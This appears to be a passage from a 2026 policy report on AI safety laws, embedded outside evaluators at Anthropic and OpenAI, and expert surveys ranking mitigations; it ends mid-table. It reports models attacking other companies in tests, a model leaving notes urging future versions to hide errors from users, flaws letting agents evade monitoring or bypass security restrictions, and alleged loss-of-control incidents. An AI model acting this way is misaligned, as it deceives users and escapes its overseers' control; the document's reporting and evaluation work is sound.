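California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped them. An earlier version of California's bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required annual independent audits from 2030. New York's final law leaves out both audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators in both states also reduced the maximum penalties, and California had considered one of $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums by nine tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any after that. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May 2026, would require third-party verification.

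Mandatory audits are of limited use without competent auditors, and California legislators proposed two bills on AI auditors and certifiers in 2025. SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. This could help expose bad auditors, though it would not provide any training.

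Companies can also promise audits without any law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that ignores it risks embarrassment and displeasing the White House, whereas one that skips an audit in Illinois can face a lawsuit from the attorney general. But the companies could start work under the accord immediately, more than a year before Illinois requires its first audit.

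### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Arab 48, however, says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security, so it is unclear how many had to answer questions on those subjects. The recipients included Chinese companies. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI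 und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests.

A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. By December, the office did not appear to have announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these rules.

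Even less is known about California. Developers have had to report incidents since January 2026, but the law, SB 53, exempts their reports from public disclosure. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymised totals by 1 January 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official page for these totals, listed none in August. The public can't tell whether developers reported any incidents in the law's first year. No penalties are known to have been imposed under SB 53. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their laws.

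The federal government may still try to override the states. The National Law Review notes that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Illinois still passed a stricter law seven months after the order. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

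In all three states, officials can let companies follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's if the federal rule is roughly as strict. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require equivalent audits.

Nobody has yet shown that any of these laws made a frontier model safer, so arguments about them rely on the legal texts, the incentives the laws create, and what happened when companies made similar rules for themselves.

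### Karnofsky's case for imperfect rules

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued against waiting for a mature science of AI risk, which he thought could take decades to develop. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor core, and drug regulators can require trials that measure specific effects on health. Nobody can study a dangerous AI model this way until it exists, and by then the danger may already be serious.

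Karnofsky proposed that companies manage risk the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. Google DeepMind had called its first framework exploratory, and OpenAI had called its own a beta version. Karnofsky thought critics would do more good by asking how often companies revised these documents, and whether they resolved the open questions listed in them, than by attacking the documents for lack of rigour. He was not satisfied by that measure, because companies had published few revisions.

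He recognised that governments find this harder. Each change to a law means another political fight, perhaps with a different balance of power, and an agency is hard to weaken once it exists. He suggested laws that require companies to publish risk practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, but let the companies decide the details. He also suggested expert government institutes with limited powers, and laws that guide courts in cases about harm from AI.

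The state laws largely follow his first suggestion, and they include some ways to improve the rules over time. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who is covered. New York's oversight office can change some requirements without new legislation. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation.

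The weakness of this approach is that companies can make their frameworks less strict, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. SB 53 lets a developer make such changes to the framework it requires, as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public would at least learn of the change and could question the reasons, which a voluntary policy does not guarantee.

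Karnofsky's argument is more convincing for reporting rules than for limits on what companies may build. A state that asks for the wrong information loses little and can ask for something else the next year. A badly chosen limit could block useful work or give false confidence in a dangerous model, and companies that had adapted to the limit might resist changing it.

### Whether vague rules change behaviour

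Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards showed that a written rule can change a company's daily work even when staff disagree about what it means. Europe's first year suggests that a legal rule may achieve much less without enforcement. A year after the duty to publish summaries of training data began, more than 30 companies had not met the standard the AI Office wanted. Some may have been relying on the later deadline for older models, and the duty has more to do with copyright than with catastrophe. But the case shows why it matters that the Commission now has the power to require those companies to explain themselves.

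The American laws should at least catch obvious omissions. When xAI released Grok 4 without the usual documentation, it risked little more than criticism. A large developer that did the same now could face a penalty in California.

A company that publishes a framework but commits to very little in it will be harder to deal with. A state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so the developer's lawyers have good reason to remove firm promises. A law meant to make promises reliable could therefore lead companies to make fewer of them. Many companies were already vague about when they would pause.

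The penalties are also small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. A fine that small is unlikely to deter a developer that expects to gain several weeks on its rivals by breaking the rules. A public lawsuit might deter it more, especially if customers or investors learned that the developer had misled them about safety.

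### Whether rules favour careless companies

Karnofsky's 2023 playbook included the objection that standards slow cautious companies and let careless ones overtake them. That is less likely under these laws than under a voluntary scheme. The most careful developers already publish frameworks and test results, so most of the extra work falls on companies that do not. California's legislators gave this as a reason for SB 53. They found that frameworks had become industry practice among major developers, but that not all of these developers reported consistently.

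A frontier developer that earns less than $500 million must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but the main penalties in all three states apply only to developers above that revenue threshold. A well-funded start-up could train a very capable model long before it earned that much, and could ignore these duties without facing those penalties. The legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies and acknowledged that they might need another law later.

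Regulators can also discourage companies from being open about danger. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that developers' warnings might partly be marketing. According to cash.ch, she added that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers that system very dangerous. Her position is reasonable, but it gives companies a reason to keep their concerns private. The US government had already restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a weakness in its safeguards. California forbids misleading statements and requires a summary of each risk assessment, but a company that never looks for a particular danger will have no findings about it to report.

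### Whether national rules reach rivals abroad

Whether these laws apply to a company depends mostly on where it does business, not where it is based. The Commission could question Chinese developers because the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Regulation therefore also binds foreign developers that want European or American customers, contrary to the common claim that it binds only domestic companies.

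The laws have little power over some of the most dangerous cases. A foreign military that trains a model for its own use never has to enter the European or American market. A developer that publishes its weights and has no business in Europe can ignore a fine, and people who have downloaded the weights will still have them if the European Commission restricts the model. Leading open-weight models were only months behind closed ones at hacking. The laws can make misuse by ordinary customers harder during those months, but they offer little protection once foreign developers publish models with the same abilities.

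### Whether laws inherit the gaps in company policies

The state laws require developers to cover much the same subjects as their voluntary frameworks did. Stelling and colleagues gave most of those frameworks very low scores. A framework that would have scored as low could probably still comply with the state laws, because they require developers to address each subject but not to do so well.

Legislators filled some gaps in company policies by adding deadlines for reporting incidents, regular summaries of the risks from internal use and, in California and Illinois, protection for employees who speak out. Few companies had offered all of this voluntarily. The laws were probably also easier to pass because they were based on company policies, as Karnofsky's experience with policymakers suggests.

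None of the states requires a developer to stop if its safeguards are inadequate. Companies had promised to do this, but were abandoning that promise while legislators wrote these laws. The European Code comes closer, because a developer that signs it agrees to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Anthropic remains a signatory, so in Europe it still has a commitment similar to the one it dropped from its own policy. Anthropic sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine the model and disagree.

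## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

European officials can now examine a model and disagree with its developer, but they do so from outside the company. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, after Dario Amodei proposed them in his September essay. The two companies' terms differ greatly, and neither appears to have given evaluators any power to stop its work.

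### What tests before release miss

Companies have usually given outside testers an early version of a model shortly before release, as OpenAI has done since GPT-4. Some testers have had less than a week. They learn how the model behaves in their tests, but they can't see what the company rewarded during training, how its staff already use the model, or whether its monitors would catch the model misbehaving.

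A pre-release test would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. Only employees saw the warnings. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which is another reason to give evaluators deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access, which lets them inspect a model's internals as well as its answers.

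METR had already begun to assess companies as well as models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little because of its sample size and framing. A reviewer can find a weak argument by reading a company's documents, but needs the company's data to learn whether the conclusion is true.

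METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher work inside OpenAI in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documentation and speak with some technical staff, but that someone accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, they found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Both flaws were in the systems around the models, so an ordinary test of a model would probably have missed them.

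OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had also agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

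Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the information. Anthropic may have agreed to some of these terms late in the talks. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

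METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

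Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. An Accenture team that published a harshly critical report would be faulting its employer's business partner.

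### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and expects to test its monitors again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

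The terms for Apollo Research are the best known. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes them at length. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and check four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
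4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without revealing it in its reasoning, a search of OpenAI's records that finds nothing proves little. The first claim is also open to doubt for at least some models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

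Six people working for four months is 24 person-months, or six person-months per claim. The outside investigators had far less time after the Hugging Face attack, when three people spent six days on site.

Apollo can see relevant code, data and training results, and can question intermediate versions of the models, but only for the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak with, and Apollo can suggest others.

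Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how much the redactions matter. The rule on interviews is stricter, because Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing rumours as findings, but it makes testimony least useful when no records support it.

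### What access has revealed so far

Neither arrangement appears to have produced a published assessment yet. METR's 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best guide to what one might contain. Anthropic treats that project as separate because it began earlier and under different terms.

METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed around 15 key staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration overall. The internal data let METR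 identify the direction of the company's error, whereas in May it could say only that the argument in an earlier report was weak.

The data also helped METR put employees' impressions in context. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The company's overall pace had only doubled. Both figures could be accurate, since faster individual work does not speed up every part of research equally. But anyone who saw only the survey would have greatly overestimated AI's overall effect.

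Anthropic had the right to redact anything in this report. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions to a report of about 100 pages removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but it couldn't overrule the redactions. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

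Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would help competitors go faster and worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a serious argument, and it is strongest for the most powerful methods of speeding up AI research, which are also the ones the public most needs someone to assess for danger.

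Under the October terms, Anthropic can redact much less. It might be able to redact a method for speeding up research as a detail of model architecture, but probably not a benchmark score. METR's next report will show how narrowly Anthropic interprets the categories of information it can redact.

### Conditions for a credible evaluation

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table compares the document's five conditions with the two arrangements whose terms are best known.

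| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence:** no ownership by the company, no other significant business with it, no payment that depends on the findings | METR takes no payment, but companies give it access and usage credits | Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation |
| **Variety:** several evaluators with different expertise, free to report disagreements | SecureBio and Faculty also work with Anthropic, with less access | Three other assessors; the first phase covers only alignment and safeguards |
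| **Transparency:** open terms, contact with the board, narrow and time-limited redactions | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can redact evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| **Protection from retaliation:** limits on lawsuits, secure funding | No known guarantee | No known guarantee |
| **Access:** equal to that of senior staff who assess risk, with private interviews | Close to this, but without model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff |

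METR's terms come closer to meeting the conditions but fall short on access, because the signatories allow exceptions only for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to violate the independence condition. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

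Apollo Research has its own rules for evaluators, including the one on financial interests shown in the table. It also shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and refuses work that would lead to its results being misrepresented. Apollo argues that examining training runs should become standard across the industry. Spotting deception takes skills that developers don't need for their products, so one outside team can develop those skills and use them at several companies. Apollo called its OpenAI pilot a first step towards broader access.

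Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance signed the conditions in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce agreed to work with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI. The evaluators seem to have had little bargaining power, which is unsurprising when the company can invite someone else.

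A company that chooses its evaluators also gains influence over them, even without formal control. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has reason to be tactful, and METR acknowledged a similar pressure in August.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help evaluators find blind spots. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Some worried employees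 might feel safer contacting the state than an evaluator in the same building, because California has whistleblower protections.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He described Altman's pledge as an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He may resent being fired, but the published terms support his main point.

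OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak with people who are not on the list, and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models most important for checking safety claims. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. That is plausible, since the accord contains little about access, but the programme does not match what Altman promised.

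OpenAI may also have legal reasons for caution, because an employee's remark in a published assessment could become evidence in a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Apollo must answer four stated questions and list what it could not assess, so readers will be able to see whether it did everything required. This is one advantage over METR's broader role at Anthropic, which lets METR follow unexpected evidence but may make it harder for outsiders to notice what it never examined.

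### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of procedure. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. Krell sells security services and is giving an opinion, but METR's heavy reliance on AI agents to read transcripts in August supports him.

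The main difference between METR and a bank examiner is authority, and more staff would not remove it. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can demand records and order changes, and the bank can neither choose the examiner nor end the examination. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If it found that a model was too dangerous to use internally, it could tell Anthropic and the public, but Anthropic would decide what to do.

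METR can publish its findings, whereas bank regulators keep most examination findings confidential. This publicity partly makes up for METR's lack of legal power, so redactions matter more here than in banking. McCandlish's argument for secrecy would be weaker if a regulator could read the full report in private, since the regulator could act on the evidence without showing it to rivals. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Congress should demand the full November report.

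### Access and security

Every outsider with deep access is another person an attacker can bribe or hack. The misuse of a contractor's login to reach Claude Mythos Preview showed this risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the problem for RUSI, a British defence research institute, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Google supported the project, for which they consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of frontier developers.

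They identify seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that lasts longer than it should. They rate each risk for six kinds of access, from sending a model ordinary questions to inspecting its internals, training data and computing infrastructure. They argue that without shared standards for managing these risks, developers restrict access for security reasons, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

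If 300 employees had access similar to that of six outside evaluators, and everyone were equally easy to compromise, adding the evaluators would increase the security risk by only 2%. But an evaluator's own organisation may be easier to hack than a frontier developer, and METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo's plan to build expertise by studying many companies would also gather several companies' secrets in one place. Reuters reports that developers worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

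This is probably why Anthropic keeps its model architecture, which an engineer could memorise, from METR. But the restriction also makes safety harder to assess. METR relied partly on information about architecture when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step. Without such information, it may not be able to tell whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

The most useful safeguards limit what evaluators can take away without restricting what they can examine. In OpenAI's summer pilot, evaluators used company devices that stayed on the premises, which made it much harder to copy weights or code. Evaluators would still remember what they had read, so a contract could also bar them from joining a rival for a time. For remote evaluations, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical protections that would let evaluators examine more than a model's answers.

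When evaluators work on a company's equipment, the company may be able to see what they search for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, for example to keep their test questions secret. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass. Evaluators could keep such tests on their own machines and use the company's devices only for its confidential records.

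Hurel and colleagues also recommend established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. Limiting access this way suits Apollo's four claims, because OpenAI and Apollo can work out in advance which records bear on them. It works less well for a general search for danger, because nobody knows beforehand which records will matter. When OpenAI's own staff found the agents' message board, they did not recognise its significance.

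Anthropic's tiers are a compromise that reserves the deepest access for an evaluator the company already knows well. OpenAI's list of approved employees is harder to defend on security grounds. An evaluator who can already read source code and training data could steal little more through a private conversation with an employee, but might learn what the company has overlooked.

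## How experts rank the measures

No company or government has compared these measures under the same conditions, so any ranking depends largely on expert opinion. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues carried out the first survey of expert opinion on what developers of highly capable AI should do. They asked 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices. 98% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that developers should adopt each of these five practices: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders audit models, limiting how people can use a model, and red teaming.

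Among 51 respondents, 98% agreement means that all but one agreed. That is strong support, but it does not rank the five practices, because respondents did not have to say which one they would give up if a company could adopt only four.

A December 2024 survey came closer to forcing a choice by asking 76 experts to judge 27 measures in four areas of risk and pick the combination they preferred. Three measures did best: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the experts supported each of these in all four areas, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination.

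This method favours measures that help a little in all four areas of risk. Protecting model weights mainly prevents theft, so it could rank low even if no other measure would stop a thief. The percentages also show what share of experts favoured a measure, not how much risk they thought it would remove.

### Legal measures: desirable or merely feasible

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked a RAND panel of 24 US experts in AI technology and policy about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. In this Delphi study, the experts answered the same questions in three rounds in January and February 2025, and could change their answers after seeing what the others said.

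The experts considered how desirable and feasible each category was. They were unsure about most categories on both counts, and they became more sceptical about feasibility by the last round. The two most promising categories were incentives for developers to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising.

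Experts may rank a measure last because they think it would work badly or because they think no legislature would pass it. The difference matters to legislators because they can do something about the second reason. The panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on what states, companies and nonprofits can do without it.

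Judgements of feasibility can go out of date quickly. In July 2026, 17 months after the panel finished, Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits of the largest developers. A funder who had ruled out mandatory audits as politically hopeless would have had to reconsider, though the law doesn't show that the panel was wrong about federal action or that the audits will reduce risk.

ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a third-party summary of the RAND report, gives average scores for how effective the measures would be with different groups: 3.3 for developers, 3.0 for users without malicious intent and 2.3 for malicious users. That order makes sense, since a terrorist has little reason to care about a safety standard or a fine. The law can still make his work harder by changing what developers let him do. The summary is not fully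 reliable, because its claims that the panel had 16 experts and that they found nearly all the categories desirable both contradict RAND's own account.

### Security projects: important or cost-effective

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, produced two rankings of the same projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated 68 possible security projects for importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the public efforts already under way. The authors then calculated cost-effectiveness:

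cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term is meant to estimate what one more project would add. If nine groups already work on a problem, the formula gives a tenth group one tenth of the value. The two rankings differ widely, as these five projects show.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI** | 46.89 | 0.18 |
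| **Confidential computing** | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| **Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems** | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| **Risk management for AI agents** | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| **Public collection of security guidance** | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Confidential computing came fourth for importance, but the experts rated it roughly a hundredth as cost-effective as a public collection of guidance. The collection came first for cost-effectiveness because it is cheap and few people are working on it, though the experts did not think it would do much to stop a state from stealing a model. Someone with a small budget could reasonably start there, but a government deciding how to protect frontier models would learn more from the importance scores.

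The formula assumes that all efforts on a problem contribute equally. That is doubtful for a technology such as confidential computing, where chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers each have to do a different part of the work. A tenth group might supply a part that the first nine lack. The researchers also couldn't count work that companies and governments keep confidential, so some projects may look more neglected than they are.

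The importance scores are also reported to two decimal places, but they are less precise than that. The experts rated projects from 1 to 5, and Gekker and colleagues converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If all 14 experts rated a project and one of them changed a 4 to a 5, its average would rise by 90/14, or about 6.4 points. The first-place project was only 11.7 points ahead of the tenth, so two such changes could reverse their order. The experts also disagreed more than average about the first-place project, a deterrence strategy. Only much larger changes in the ratings would move the collection of guidance near the top for importance.

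Two projects, audit protocols and risk management for AI agents, were in the top ten on both measures. The authors left audit protocols, which scored second, off the published list of the most cost-effective projects because they had already selected them for their importance. Three of the authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the method. The authors disclose this and say that independent reviewers checked whether the method favoured the company. The scores came from the workshop and the seven effort raters, so the conflict of interest is a reason to treat the audit result with caution but not to dismiss it.

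### Where AI safety leaders want more effort

In February 2026, people invited to a summit on existential risk answered a survey on where their community should direct its resources, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. They rated how resources for several kinds of risk should change, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, +0.78. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. The negative result came almost entirely from respondents who expected highly capable AI after 2032.

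Respondents could also pick, from a list of 14 fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and US–China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

They may still have considered technical research important, because the survey asked about the value of additional effort now, and many people in this community already do technical research. One respondent explained that all the options deserved much more support, so the answers mostly reflected which were most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it.

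A researcher who commented on the results suspected that respondents had understood the question in two ways. Some may have assumed that the total budget could grow and voted for more of almost everything, while others may have assumed that it was fixed, so that more for one risk meant less for another. A score of −0.14 could therefore mean that respondents wanted cuts, or it could result from the two readings of the question.

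The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had then given them essays recommending the priority that ranked first in the survey. An organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it smaller than the critic suggested. The organiser said that attendees' own votes had made those essays prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them.

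### How much mitigation might help as a whole

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked how much risk would remain after mitigation. They surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts with relevant knowledge estimated the chance of catastrophe over the next five years, once assuming that companies and governments would add no further measures against AI risks and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

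The experts' average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% without new measures and about 12% with them. The estimate fell from 21% to about 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers. On average, the experts thought reasonable efforts would remove a little under half of the first two risks and more than half of the third. All 24 risks remained at 5% or higher.

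These figures are the closest any of the surveys comes to measuring total effect, but they are for a package that Saeri and colleagues left undefined. They kept the description short because they worried that details, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers. One expert may therefore have imagined voluntary testing and another strict licensing. The estimates for the most serious risks may also have fallen more partly because they started higher.

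The percentages are probably less trustworthy than the direction of the change. A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally serious harm that is hard to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, used a much lower threshold for deaths in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of such an event by that year.

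That is lower than the 21.5% the other panel gave to a single category of risk over roughly the same period. The harms that are hard to count may explain part of the difference. Selection may explain some of the rest, since people who volunteer for a study of AI risk tend to be worried about it, and these volunteers rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

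The Forecasting Research Institute also compared slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance in the slow scenario and a 10% chance in the rapid one that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100.

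These forecasts imply that a measure that moved the world from the rapid scenario to the slow one would remove four fifths of the risk. That is a larger proportional reduction than the experts in the other study expected from pragmatic mitigation. But none of the measures taken in 2026 came close to slowing progress that much, and the experts who made these forecasts were comparing two possible worlds, not estimating the effects of a policy. AI might progress slowly because progress is technically difficult, and that difficulty would also affect the risk in ways that a law or a company's pause would not.

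Forecasters in the same survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US order against Fable 5 came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the model. Some forecasters expected a restriction early because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, which they took as evidence that models had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Others expected it late, arguing that governments have less reason to intervene when companies withhold models voluntarily. If the second group is right, careful lab practice could delay binding rules, which would reduce the total benefit of that practice.

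### Why the lists differ

| Who was asked | What they compared | What came out on top | What a high rank means |
|---|---|---|---|
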